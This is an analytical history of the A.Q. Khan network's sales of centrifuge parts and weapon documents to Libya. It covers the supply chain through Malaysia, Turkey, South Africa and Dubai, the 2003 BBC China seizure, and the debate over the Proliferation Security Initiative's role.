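Albright and Hinderstein date Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges to the late 1990s. The IAEA dates it to after two sample centrifuges arrived in September 2000. The later date is more likely because IAEA investigators had seen shipping and payment records. One of the samples lacked the coating that protects a centrifuge from corrosive uranium gas, so Libya could not have enriched uranium with it. In January 2004, inspectors found the parts for the main order still in unopened boxes.

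### The weapon documents

Libya reportedly handed over the bomb papers in two white plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. The papers themselves contained no direct evidence that they came from Pakistan, but they included dated notes in English from lectures by named Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers also mocked Munir Khan, who headed the rival Pakistani programme, so they probably worked for A.Q. Khan. Albright and Hinderstein inferred from these clues that China had given the material to Pakistan in the early 1980s.

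The warhead appeared to be one that China had tested on a missile in 1966. It was too big for Libya's Scud missiles but would have fit missiles that Iran and North Korea already had. That is one reason to suspect the network offered them the design too. Both countries denied receiving a weapon design.

Libya said it had not assessed whether the documents were credible. In 2004 the IAEA called this "surprising", because Libya was putting so much effort into enrichment at the time. Inspectors then visited military laboratories, workshops and universities and found no sign of weapons work. By 2008 the agency had concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components, and it called the denial "not inconsistent". This leaves open whether the Libyans ignored the documents or studied them without leaving a trace.

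Members of the network had kept their own weapon information, some of it more recent than what inspectors had seen in Iran. The IAEA was especially worried that much of the network's material was electronic. Libya had received full sets of drawings for both centrifuges, with assembly and test manuals, on two compact disks. Libya said the weapon documents had come only on paper. Inspectors could seal those papers and take the disks out of Libya, but they could not count the other copies.

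### What the centrifuges could have produced

Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 500 P1 centrifuges could produce about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year, and that the plant Libya ordered could produce enough for roughly ten bombs a year. Holdren estimates that a relatively efficient bomb requires 5,000 separative work units (SWU), which corresponds to about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent. Together, these estimates imply that each P1 would have to deliver about 2.5 SWU a year.

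- A quarter of a bomb takes 1,250 SWU. Divided among 500 machines, this comes to 2.5 SWU per P1 per year.
- Ten bombs take 50,000 SWU. Divided among 10,000 machines, this comes to 5 SWU per P2 per year.

The two estimates are therefore consistent if a P2 does twice the work of a P1. This is plausible because the P2 spins faster and 5 SWU is only a tenth of what a modern commercial machine produces.

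Real machines may perform much worse. Iran's version of the P1 delivers no more than 1 SWU a year by Holdren's figures, and at that rate 500 machines would need ten years rather than four to enrich enough uranium for one efficient bomb. If Libya's P2s had fallen short by the same proportion, the plant would still have supported a serious weapons programme, with enough enriched uranium each year for four efficient bombs or two of the simplest design.

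Each P2 centrifuge had roughly 100 components, so 10,000 of them required about a million parts. A centrifuge with one bad part may fail. If one part in a thousand were faulty, and the faults were spread at random, about one machine in ten would contain at least one faulty part.

Libya would also have run short of uranium hexafluoride gas. At 232 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of bomb material, ten efficient bombs a year would require about 58 tonnes of uranium, or 86 tonnes as hexafluoride. The 20 tonnes of gas that Libya discussed with the network would have been enough for about two bombs, and the 2 tonnes it received were enough for less than a quarter of one.

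Libya had plenty of raw uranium. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, enough to feed the planned centrifuges for about 27 years. But it could not turn the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In 1986 it had acquired a conversion plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary, but the plant came without instructions for assembling or running it. Libya had also ordered equipment for making the gas, which never arrived.

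### Why Iran got further than Libya

Libya bought the most complete package but said it never put any uranium into its centrifuges. Iran bought much less, but by 3 November 2007 inspectors had verified 2,952 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, in 18 groups of 164, and samples showed enrichment of up to 4 percent. The network had supplied parts for about 500 machines, so Iran must have made most of the centrifuges itself or bought parts elsewhere. The IAEA's findings about Iranian workshops mainly support the first explanation.

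Time accounts for some of the difference. Iran had owned P1 drawings for twenty years by then, while Libya gave up its programme six years after its first assembled machines arrived. Libya told the IAEA that it had successfully tested a single P1 by October 2000, three years after that delivery, though the agency's 2004 account dated the successful tests to 2002. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, was therefore slightly unfair when he told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans "weren't able to even get the centrifuges that they bought working". Iran first tested P1s successfully at the end of the 1990s, about five years after its own large delivery, but it was trying to make its own machines, which is harder than using ones assembled in Pakistan, as Libya did. Libya never finished any of the small groups of linked machines it began to install in late 2000.

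Libya began centrifuge work in the early 1980s, several years before Iran bought its first drawings, and had help from a European expert with relevant experience. By Libya's account, it still had no working centrifuge when he left in 1992.

That episode also complicates the argument from tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and documents do not convey. Iran's experience supports the argument. Iran had detailed manufacturing drawings from 1987 but still struggled to make reliable machines a decade later, and its officials kept asking the network technical questions. Libya sent engineers abroad to train in welding, heat treatment, computerised machining and quality control, but said that nobody gave them practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge. Yet Libya had employed an experienced man for about ten years with little result. His skill may have been of the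 wrong kind, and few records of his work survive, but an expert also needs capable workshops and enough colleagues to learn from him.

The strongest explanation is Libya's weak engineering base. The official refused Khan in 1984 for this reason. Twenty years later, the IAEA visited two Libyan universities and found only one department with a laboratory that would be of some use for weapons research. Libya's casting and welding institutes were better equipped, but the government had set them up only between 1994 and 1998.

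Iran could use workshops, most of which belonged to its military industries. The contractor who worked on the P2 centrifuge found nearly everything he needed inside the country, except bearings, oils and magnets. When he tried to buy tens of thousands of magnets abroad, the suppliers cancelled the orders. Iran also had Chinese uranium conversion technology, and by November 2007 it had produced about 266 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. Libya had uranium ore but depended on a smuggler for uranium hexafluoride.

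These explanations are hard to separate, because Iran's workshops improved while its engineers were failing with the P1. Over ten years of working with bad centrifuges, the engineers learned things that Libya had hoped to skip learning by ordering a finished plant. With only two countries to compare, nobody can say how much of Iran's progress came from the workshops it started with and how much came from practice.

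Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could still have assembled its plant in four or five years if the network had kept helping. The network offered continuing technical assistance, which might have made up for some of what Libya lacked. But by the end of 2003 it had delivered no rotors for the main order.

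## How workshops in third countries and traders in Dubai supplied Libya

Libya's order for 10,000 P2 centrifuges required about a million parts. Khan's network divided the work among companies in several countries. Most of them made or sold a small piece of the plant and had little reason to ask about the rest. The IAEA lists thirteen countries whose companies made or shipped the goods: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2003, so the network also used companies in countries that had agreed to control nuclear exports.

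The best-documented part of the order is a set of aluminium components from Malaysia, some of which the Italian authorities took off a ship in October 2003. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged this part of the order. According to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Tahir took over his family's trading company in 1985, won contracts to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory, and got to know Khan and his European suppliers. He told the police that in 1994 or 1995 he had forwarded two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, brought in two briefcases.

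The police report is the fullest account of the Malaysian order, but much of it only repeats what Tahir said. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the police were also investigating a company whose largest shareholder was the prime minister's son, though he had no management role.

### Aluminium from Singapore

In late 2001 a small Malaysian company called Prisma Wibawa, which soon became Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), was buying aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal supplier. The police put the total at 300 tonnes. Bikar got the metal from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia and delivered it as tubes and rods, some partly machined.

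Export law barely restricted these purchases. The police say the aluminium was not a controlled material, and they seem to be right about most of it. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a June 2002 invoice for tubes of a stronger alloy, which is on nuclear dual-use lists and usually needs a licence. A company near SCOPE made P1 rotors from such tubes. Singapore was outside the NSG, so whether Bikar needed a licence there depended on Singapore's own law. Officials in Europe or Russia could have checked the metal earlier, but they would have seen a sale to a metal dealer, in some cases from a German company to its own subsidiary.

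Bikar's staff saw more than any official, because they knew the exact shapes and who wanted them. In March 2002 Bikar asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes, originally from a Russian company, were of poor quality. SCOPE had sent drawings to show the faults, and nobody disguised these ordinary commercial complaints.

The complaint is also relevant to a dispute about Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who had asked SCOPE to send the drawings. He later worked for the CIA with his father and brother, and has said that he falsified some of the centrifuge parts. The institute argues that in March 2002 he still seemed to want to make good parts.

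### Machining in Malaysia

SCOPE's factory in Shah Alam had about 30 permanent staff and made precision parts for the car, oil and gas industries. Tahir offered it a contract worth 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million) for 14 types of part, all of them stationary. The staff thought the parts were for oil and gas customers in Dubai. A P2 centrifuge has roughly a hundred different parts, so the contract fits Albright and Hinderstein's estimate that SCOPE made 15 percent of the components for Libya.

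Urs Tinner ran the technical side. The police say he became a full-time consultant in April 2002, though a Bikar delivery note from November 2001 names him as the contact. He equipped the factory with machine tools from Britain and France, and bought some of the equipment through his father, Friedrich, and a company owned by his brother, Marco. When the staff finished a part, he took the drawing back. He erased the drawings on SCOPE's computers, and in October 2003 he left with his hard disk and his personnel file. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this.

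Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such parts, so SCOPE did not need a licence to export them. A Scomi spokeswoman said the company only had to follow routine customs procedures. The story about oil and gas therefore probably served in place of a false end-user certificate.

Article III.2 of the NPT covers specially designed equipment and bound Malaysia as a party to the treaty, so the police were wrong to write that the NPT has no control over equipment such as centrifuge components. But Malaysia had no export law that applied the article to these parts.

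An inspector might not have recognised the parts anyway. Malaysian nuclear experts looked at photographs of the seized parts and told the police that they could belong to many kinds of machine. The experts had an interest in saying so, but they were also looking at loose parts without the drawings. Nobody on SCOPE's staff had the experience that had let Emerson's manager in Swindon recognise the inverter order. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that one of SCOPE's managers said its engineers lacked the expertise to know what the parts were for, and that the company said up to 30 other Malaysian firms could have made them. The network could therefore choose among manufacturers that were skilled enough to make centrifuge parts but had never seen a centrifuge.

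### New names in Dubai

SCOPE's records show four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai, although the customer in the contract was Gulf Technical Industries. A delivery note dated 1 August 2002 is addressed to Gulf Technical, but Tinner had the consignment sent to a third firm, the Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. That date is four months before the first of the four shipments, so either somebody misdated the note or SCOPE made a delivery that the police did not count.

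Gulf Technical Industries, which traded engineering products, was founded by Peter Griffin, a British businessman who has said he supplied Khan in the early years of Pakistan's programme. His son Paul later ran it. Scomi's executives said Tahir had claimed to represent the company, while American and British investigators believed the company had put the parts on the ship to Libya, according to another Taipei Times report. The Griffins say they had no dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment. Scomi's account does not rule out that Tahir used the company's name without permission, in which case the Griffins may not have known about this contract.

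Tahir's SMB Computer was part of a group that sold computers and other information technology. President George W. Bush said in February 2004 that Tahir used it as a front for moving centrifuge parts, Arabian Business reported. Tahir's brother replied that the group dealt only in legal computer sales and that Tahir had no stake in it, but Dubai's records listed Tahir as SMB Computer's founder, with an initial share of 49 percent. The brother may have been right about the sales, but a business with real customers makes better cover than an invented one because its shipments and bank transfers look normal. The network also used invented companies. In Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*, a former colleague of Khan's said that Khan would set up dozens of them for a shipment, each "a fax machine and an empty office", and close them after the deal.

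According to Time, the network sold SCOPE's parts to Libya through SMB as "used machinery". The parts that the Italians seized were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, so the network cannot have repackaged them very thoroughly. The deception was in the paperwork, and anyone who opened a box would have found new aluminium parts from a Malaysian factory. But customs officers in Dubai had little reason to open one, and officials in Libya knew what was coming.

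### Why Dubai suited the trade

In the mid-1990s, Dubai re-exported up to 70 percent of its imports, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Dubai*, and almost half of those re-exports went to Iran. A container of machinery that arrived from Malaysia and left for Libya therefore looked like ordinary trade. Workers could also clear a sea cargo, take it to the airport and load it onto a plane in four hours.

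Traders in Dubai had few export laws to comply with. In 1992 the American embassy reported that it knew of no export control laws in the United Arab Emirates. A few years later, American officials said that the existing controls were meant to stop smuggling of goods such as stolen cars, drugs and art. The Emirates joined the NPT in 1995 but at first issued no regulations to carry it out. Albright and Hinderstein found in 2005 that shipments through Dubai's free zone still faced few meaningful controls. Most of the equipment that inspectors found in Libya had come through Dubai, some of it more than once.

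Foreigners could easily set up a company in Dubai. Emirati law normally required a local citizen to own 51 percent, as one did at SMB Computer. But in the Jebel Ali Free Zone, a foreigner could own the whole company and paid no corporate or personal income tax, according to the Wisconsin Project. Outside the zone, local ownership did not guarantee much scrutiny. A second Dubai company, which had ordered electrical parts for centrifuges from Canada, used a business name connected with the Emirati sponsor after whom SMB was named, according to the Washington Institute. This does not show that he knew what either company was shipping.

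American officials described Dubai's customs officers in the 1990s as professional and "very willing to cooperate on hot tips". But the officers needed a tip to find the network's containers, which looked like thousands of others, and a tip did not always lead to a seizure. In October 2003 the Emirati director of customs refused an American request to detain 66 triggered spark gaps (electrical switches that can be used in nuclear weapons) bound for Pakistan, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Twenty Five Years of Transshipments Through the United Arab Emirates*. That same month, two weeks after the seizure in Italy, Tahir sent another consignment through Dubai to Libya.

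The Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* links the country's lax export controls to its attempt to stay on good terms with both Iran and the United States. Washington also had a political reason not to insist on stricter controls, because the Emirates hosted American troops. The Wisconsin Project's *Nukes ‘R’ Us* criticises Washington for doing little to press the Emirates.

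### Motors, pipework and machine tools

The Malaysian parts would have been useless to Libya without equipment from other suppliers.

| What Libya needed | Main source | In the NSG in 2003? |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary aluminium parts | SCOPE, Malaysia | No |
| Motors, power supplies and ring magnets | Workshops in Turkey, using parts from Europe and elsewhere | Yes |
| Equipment to feed gas into the centrifuges and take it out | Tradefin, South Africa | Yes |
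| Machine tools and furnaces for a workshop in Libya | Mostly Europe, especially from or through Spain and Italy | Yes |
| P2 rotors | No successful supplier | |

In November 2001 SCOPE's predecessor bought aluminium for the motor housings from Bikar in Singapore and had it sent to a company in Switzerland for machining. The finished housings went to Turkey, where another part of the network installed the motors. The Turkish workshops also made frequency converters, the same kind of equipment that Pakistan had bought from Swindon as inverters, according to Dawn. The workshops then sent their goods to Dubai under false end-user certificates.

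The Malaysian police named two Turkish suppliers. Gunas Jireh, a former Siemens employee, allegedly sent aluminium castings and a dynamo, and Selim Alguadis, an engineer, allegedly sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. Neither allegation had led to a conviction by 2012, and few people expected the criminal case in Turkey to lead to one.

The machine tools were for a plant called Workshop 1001, where Libya was to make parts it could not buy abroad. Tahir told the police that Peter Griffin had drawn up the layout. The police report also alleges that Griffin supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use the lathe. Malaysiakini's *Japans nuclear trail leads to Malaysia* reports that SCOPE bought a measuring instrument from the Japanese manufacturer Mitutoyo in late 2001, and that IAEA inspectors found it at a Libyan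 nuclear research site two years later. SCOPE would have looked like an ordinary customer to Mitutoyo's staff because it was a precision engineering company in Malaysia.

### The plant in a South African factory

According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, which draws on police statements and court papers, Tradefin's part began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir asked another guest, Gerhard Wisser, whether his engineering company in South Africa could make some pipework. Wisser, a German who had worked for South Africa's former nuclear programme, was going through an expensive divorce. Tahir offered him a $1 million commission to find a manufacturer. Gotthard Lerch, the German vacuum engineer who had supplied Pakistan in the 1980s, was also there, and Tahir wanted him to check the drawings.

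Tahir said the pipes were for a refinery in the Emirates. "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that," Wisser told the police. Wisser took the job to Johan Meyer, who owned Tradefin and had worked on uranium enrichment for the South African government. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and dealt with him through Wisser. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Meyer called the pile "the beast". Wisser lent him an engineer, Daniel Geiges, to improve the drawings.

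By May 2003 Tradefin had a two-storey steel system of pipes, pumps and valves that could serve 1,000 centrifuges, a tenth of the number Libya had ordered. The network would have needed more systems or a much larger one. A South African official valued the equipment at about $33 million, nearly ten times the value of SCOPE's contract. Two visitors who said they were Egyptian spent a week testing it. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who would receive the system, and got no answers. His staff packed the system into 11 containers, which never left the factory.

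Tradefin also tried to make P2 rotors. Gulf Technical Industries sent it a suitable lathe from Dubai in late 2000, but the special steel needed for the rotors was not available in South Africa. Tradefin returned the lathe a year later, and American officials eventually found it in Libya. Controls on the steel may explain why the network failed to deliver rotors, but rotors are also the hardest part to make, so the steel may not have been the only obstacle.

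### How NSG membership helped the network

Malaysia fits the usual explanation that smugglers look for countries with weak export laws, but Turkey and South Africa fit it less well. Albright and Hinderstein found that Turkey's and South Africa's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made the network's purchases easier, because companies there could buy from other members "essentially without checks on their potential end use".

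This is a plausible result of how licensing works. Turkey looks like a safe destination to a German or Swiss official considering an export, because it has accepted the group's guidelines and full-scope safeguards and has its own export control officials. The exporter's government therefore relies on the Turkish authorities to ask about re-exports. If they accept a false certificate from Dubai, neither government has made a serious check.

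Members of the group told one another about the exports they refused but not about the sales they approved, so this sharing could not fill the gap. A network could avoid refusals by buying small quantities for respectable-looking companies in member countries, and the other members would not hear about the purchases.

South Africa's case shows that membership did not guarantee enforcement. Meyer built the system in an open part of his factory, where visitors could see it. In December 2003, American officials asked South Africa to investigate evidence that Tradefin had supplied Libya. The police found evidence only of the lathe that Gulf Technical had sent and later got back. They did not find the 11 containers in a corner of the factory until they raided it on 1 September 2004. Wisser had meanwhile urged Meyer to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings, but Meyer, whose lawyer said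 he regarded the system as "a work of art", kept them.

Exporters in other member countries treated membership in the group as evidence that a government checked its own companies, and they were wrong about Turkey and South Africa. This doesn't mean the two countries should have been outside the group, because without its rules they might have had weaker laws, as Malaysia did.

### Who knew

Most of the middlemen whose cases ended in court first denied knowing what they were doing, then admitted it. Wisser and Geiges initially said they thought the South African system was for water purification. Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Progress in Wisser nuke trial* (2007), and Geiges later admitted his part. Lerch gave up his claim of innocence in a German plea bargain and admitted illegally exporting vacuum technology for enrichment between 1999 and 2003, as Arms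 Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports. The three Tinners admitted to a Swiss court that they had knowingly helped Libya's weapons programme. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* reports that the Tinners had received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir.

Peter Griffin's case is less clear. No court has tested the allegations against him, which come largely from Tahir, an unreliable witness. Tahir did not tell the Malaysian police about Tradefin. Their report says only that Lerch had tried and failed to get pipes from South Africa, even though the finished system was already in its containers by then. The police did have a note from March 2001, apparently signed by Griffin, that recommended machinery for the Malaysian factory, including a machine that Urs Tinner later bought. The note supports the claim that Griffin advised on the factory, but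 does not show that he knew what it would make.

Meyer knew he was building part of an enrichment plant, but his lawyer said he did not know it was for Libya. He had worked in the industry and could recognise the equipment, so Tahir could not deceive him as he had deceived SCOPE. Tahir could only withhold the customer's name, and Meyer went on working without it. Customs officers could have learned far more by asking Meyer what the system was for than by reading his paperwork.

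SCOPE's managers were probably deceived. If the company made all the parts implied by its 15 percent share, it earned about $23 for each, which was hardly enough to buy anyone's silence. It also shipped the parts in boxes with its logo, which would have been foolish if the managers knew they were supplying a secret weapons programme. But they let a consultant take away every drawing, and they ought to have noticed when a precision measuring instrument left for Libya. Albright and Rietz list SCOPE's directors and employees, and the former head of Bikar Metal Asia, among the people involved with the network whom nobody prosecuted. Bikar had less excuse than SCOPE for not asking questions, because it was a specialist metal dealer and one of the alloys it sold was on the control lists.

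## The BBC China seizure and the Proliferation Security Initiative

Export controls had not stopped SCOPE's centrifuge parts, and in autumn 2003 Tahir sent five containers of them from Dubai towards Libya on the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship. The remaining option was interdiction, which means stopping and searching a shipment in transit and seizing its cargo. American officials later presented the seizure of the containers as an early success of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a voluntary arrangement for such operations that President Bush had announced in May 2003.

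### The diversion to Taranto

American and British intelligence agencies learned in late September that the BBC China was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. The ship had loaded in Dubai and was heading for Tripoli through the Suez Canal. German authorities were told, and the ship's owner, BBC Chartering and Logistic of Hamburg, agreed to cooperate. The freighter changed course soon after leaving the canal, when it was less than two days from Libya. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004) adds that a US Navy ship escorted it to port.

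On 4 October the *BBC China* made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, cites one account in which American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. American military trucks then took the five containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. The ship's manifest did not list the cargo, so an inspector who checked only the papers would have found nothing wrong.

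The Royal Malaysia Police later listed about 25,400 aluminium parts of nine types from the containers. They included 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which suggests a batch for about 2,200 centrifuges, or more than a fifth of Libya's order. The batch was incomplete, with only 608 top spacers, for example.

American officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars. SCOPE's entire contract was worth $3.4 million, so the officials may have meant the price Libya paid. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, recalled that the agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When confronted with that figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

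The governments involved kept the seizure secret for nearly three months. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers asked the Malaysian police for help in investigating Tahir and SCOPE, and three days later the police briefed Malaysia's prime minister. The public learned of the operation on 31 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. American officials still insisted that the shipment had not come from Pakistan, which was true of where the parts were made but misleading about who sold them. In January 2004 the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, declined to tell parliament where the ship had sailed from or where the parts came from (Hansard, 2004).

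### The container from Turkey

In March 2004, three months after Libya renounced its weapons programmes, another container of P2 parts arrived there, and Libya reported it to the IAEA. An expert familiar with the agency's investigation told Reuters that the parts had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai, according to Business Recorder.

It is less certain that this container had been on the BBC China. The IAEA wrote only that the container had "escaped the attention" of the authorities that seized the ship. Arms Control Today's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* cites IAEA officials as saying it was on board, and according to a Guardian report in the Mail & Guardian, the ship carried it on to Libya. Tahir had also told the Malaysian police that the ship was carrying goods from his Turkish supplier Gunas Jireh, and that nobody had stopped those goods.

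The BBC China was less than two days from Libya in early October, but these accounts do not explain why the container did not arrive until March. It may have waited in a port, or Jireh's goods and the March container may have been separate consignments. It still seems more likely that the container was on the BBC China, since Tahir's claim and the IAEA officials' account both support this. The police published his claim on 20 February 2004, before the container arrived, so Western governments had at least a public hint that they had missed something.

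The officials at Taranto apparently worked from a list of container numbers, which could be no more complete than the intelligence behind it. The agencies had informants in the network by then, but they probably knew more about its Malaysian branch than its Turkish one. David Albright told Reuters that the March delivery showed a "failure of export controls". It was also a failure of interdiction, despite the operation's good intelligence and cooperative shipowner.

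### What the PSI lets governments do

The final impetus for the PSI was the failure to stop a shipment of North Korean missiles, according to *Sailing Into Uncharted Waters* (Persbo and Davis, 2004), a study for the British American Security Information Council. In December 2002 Spanish commandos boarded the Sosan, a Cambodian-registered ship carrying the missiles to Yemen. They could board it because it was not properly identifying itself, but they had no legal right to confiscate the missiles, so the shipment continued.

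Bush announced the PSI in Kraków on 31 May 2003. The other ten founding states were Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. They agreed on a statement of principles in Paris that September, a month before the seizure. *Interdiction Under the Proliferation Security Initiative* (Chamberlain, 2003) summarises the statement's four commitments: to interdict suspected transfers of weapons of mass destruction, to share information quickly, to strengthen national and international law, and to take specific action against suspect cargoes in transit.

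The Initiative's commitments are political promises and create no new legal powers. Existing maritime law still determines who may stop a ship, and a coastal state's powers shrink with distance from its shore.

| Where the ship is | Who may stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Port or other internal waters | The coastal state, with full jurisdiction | Ku Wol San, India, 1999 |
| Territorial waters | The coastal state, usually only if its law makes the trafficking a crime, because foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" | Baltic Sky, Greece, June 2003 |
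| Contiguous zone, just beyond territorial waters | The coastal state, if the cargo breaks its customs laws and is going to or from its mainland | |
| Exclusive economic zone and high seas | The state whose flag the ship flies, or another state with its permission; any navy may board a stateless ship | Sosan, December 2002 |

The diversion to Taranto mattered because Italy could search the BBC China in port, whatever flag it flew. If the owner had refused to change course, the US Navy would normally have needed the flag state's permission to board the ship on the high seas.

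John Bolton, the State Department official who promoted the PSI most strongly, claimed wider powers in July 2003. He said that participants could board a ship if it showed no flag, if it flew a "flag of convenience" (the flag of a country with which its owner has little connection), if its home state gave permission, or if it posed a threat that justified self-defence. He was right about stateless ships and permission, but a country that grants a flag of convenience keeps jurisdiction over the ship.

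Self-defence is also a weak basis for stopping centrifuge parts, which may be years away from contributing to a bomb. Persbo and Davis considered the related argument that a "grave and imminent peril" might excuse an otherwise illegal boarding. They thought it might work for a nuclear device in terrorist hands but would be very hard to make for a single shipment to a state's weapons programme. The Security Council could authorise boardings beyond territorial waters, but Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, did not.

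The United States has its own reasons to be careful about changing the law of the sea. During negotiations over the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it and the Soviet Union wanted free passage for their nuclear-armed submarines and for ships carrying weapons of mass destruction. A general ban on transporting such weapons by sea would have applied to both countries. Critics of the PSI feared that its participants would instead restrict other countries' cargoes while keeping their own freedom of movement.

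American diplomats tried to get round the problem by negotiating ship-boarding agreements with flag states in advance. These set out a fast procedure for one government to ask another for consent to stop and search a ship. The United States signed one with Liberia in February 2004 and another with Panama that May. Both were useful partners because they had the most foreign ships on their registers. The Marshall Islands and Croatia followed by June 2005, and Mongolia became the eighth partner in October 2007. Many other flag states are developing countries that earn foreign currency from registration fees, and Persbo and Davis expected some to want economic or security incentives before cooperating.

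NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* says the PSI has no treaty or permanent staff. Participants call it "an activity, not an organization". By 2008 a group of experts from 20 states was planning its exercises and meeting three or four times a year. This informality makes the PSI easy to join and lets a few governments act without waiting for the others, whereas a Nuclear Suppliers Group decision requires consensus. But every operation depends on someone knowing about the shipment and on a flag state, port state or shipowner being willing to help, and a government that wants the shipment to arrive can refuse.

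### The dispute over credit

On the day the seizure became public, the State Department cited it as evidence of the PSI's value. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, said the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the parts. Bolton made similar claims that year. Albright and Hinderstein also credited the PSI.

John Wolf, who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau at the time of the seizure, disagreed. In May 2005 he told Arms Control Today that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came from earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". The magazine published both statements in Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*.

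The administration then became more careful. On 31 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman explained that other efforts had helped find and stop the shipment and that the PSI had been at an early stage. Another official, Stephen Rademaker, argued that it was impossible to say whether an interdiction involving several PSI countries was a PSI operation. That is a reasonable description of an informal arrangement, but it also lets officials credit the PSI with almost anything its members do together.

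The evidence favours Wolf. The intelligence came from an investigation that began before the PSI, and the operation relied on the owner's cooperation and Italy's authority over its own port, neither of which required the PSI. Germany had also stopped proliferation-related shipments in transit before the PSI. Wolf had no obvious wish to belittle the PSI, which he called a "very important initiative if made to work". Albright and Hinderstein's support carries less weight than the accounts of officials who knew the operation.

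The PSI may still have helped a little. Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States had been discussing interdiction since June, and officials who had recently met may have found it easier to act within a few days. But there is no evidence that Germany or Italy would have refused without the PSI.

### Why Libya gave up its programme

Bolton said in September 2004 that the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision to give up its weapons of mass destruction. The timing gives his claim some support. According to HeraldNet, before the seizure Libya had not set a date for American and British experts to visit its weapons sites, and they arrived within two weeks of it. Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would abandon its programmes.

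But the seizure cannot explain why Libya started negotiating, because the secret talks had begun about six months earlier. Libya had other reasons to negotiate. It wanted relief from American sanctions, and its nuclear programme was making slow progress. The talks also began around the time of the invasion of Iraq, which Bush had justified by pointing to weapons of mass destruction.

The seizure probably had its greatest effect on how much Libya was willing to disclose. Libya kept receiving parts during the talks, which suggests that Gaddafi was either keeping his options open or hoping to avoid giving up everything. Officials told reporters that Washington had known about Libya's chemical weapons but was surprised by its continuing interest in nuclear ones. That is hard to reconcile with Wolf's account of a long effort to track Khan's network, and the officials may have been protecting their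 sources. The five containers gave the American and British negotiators evidence they could show the Libyans without revealing who had informed on the network. One American official said that Tripoli "saw how much we knew about what they were doing".

The seizure probably sped up a decision Libya was already moving towards and made it harder to leave out the centrifuges. American officials who wanted to advertise the seizure claimed that it led to the visits, but Libya might have set a date that month anyway. Nobody can say whether the talks would eventually have uncovered the nuclear programme without the seizure. By March 2004, at least, the Libyans seem to have meant what they had announced, because they reported the container from Turkey when they could have hidden it.

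### What later interdictions looked like

The United States has claimed many other successes for the PSI but described few of them. In May 2005 Rice spoke of 11 successful efforts in nine months. Three years later, two former officials wrote that "dozens" of interdictions had slowed nuclear and missile programmes. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* reports five cases that the US government briefly described to foreign officials in May 2008.

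| Date | Goods and destination | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip |
| November 2006 | Steel plates for Iran, possibly for missiles | A third country stopped them, and they went back to the supplier's country |
| February 2007 | American equipment for testing missile parts, bound for Syria | Port officials seized it and returned it to the United States |
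| April 2007 | A chemical for rocket propellant, bound for Iran | An Asian port sent it back to the country of origin |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo on a planned Syrian flight to and from North Korea | A country on the route refused overflight rights |

Licensing officers, port authorities and air traffic officials handled these five cases, mostly with powers they already had. None involved a boarding on the high seas. One was an ordinary licence refusal, which shows that export controls and interdiction overlap.

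In four of the five cases, the transfer broke national export law or a Security Council resolution, so the governments might have stopped it without the PSI. Boese concluded that no one could know whether they would have. He also reported that an American official defined a PSI success as any time "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". With a definition that broad, a rising number of successes could reflect more smuggling, better enforcement or more generous counting.

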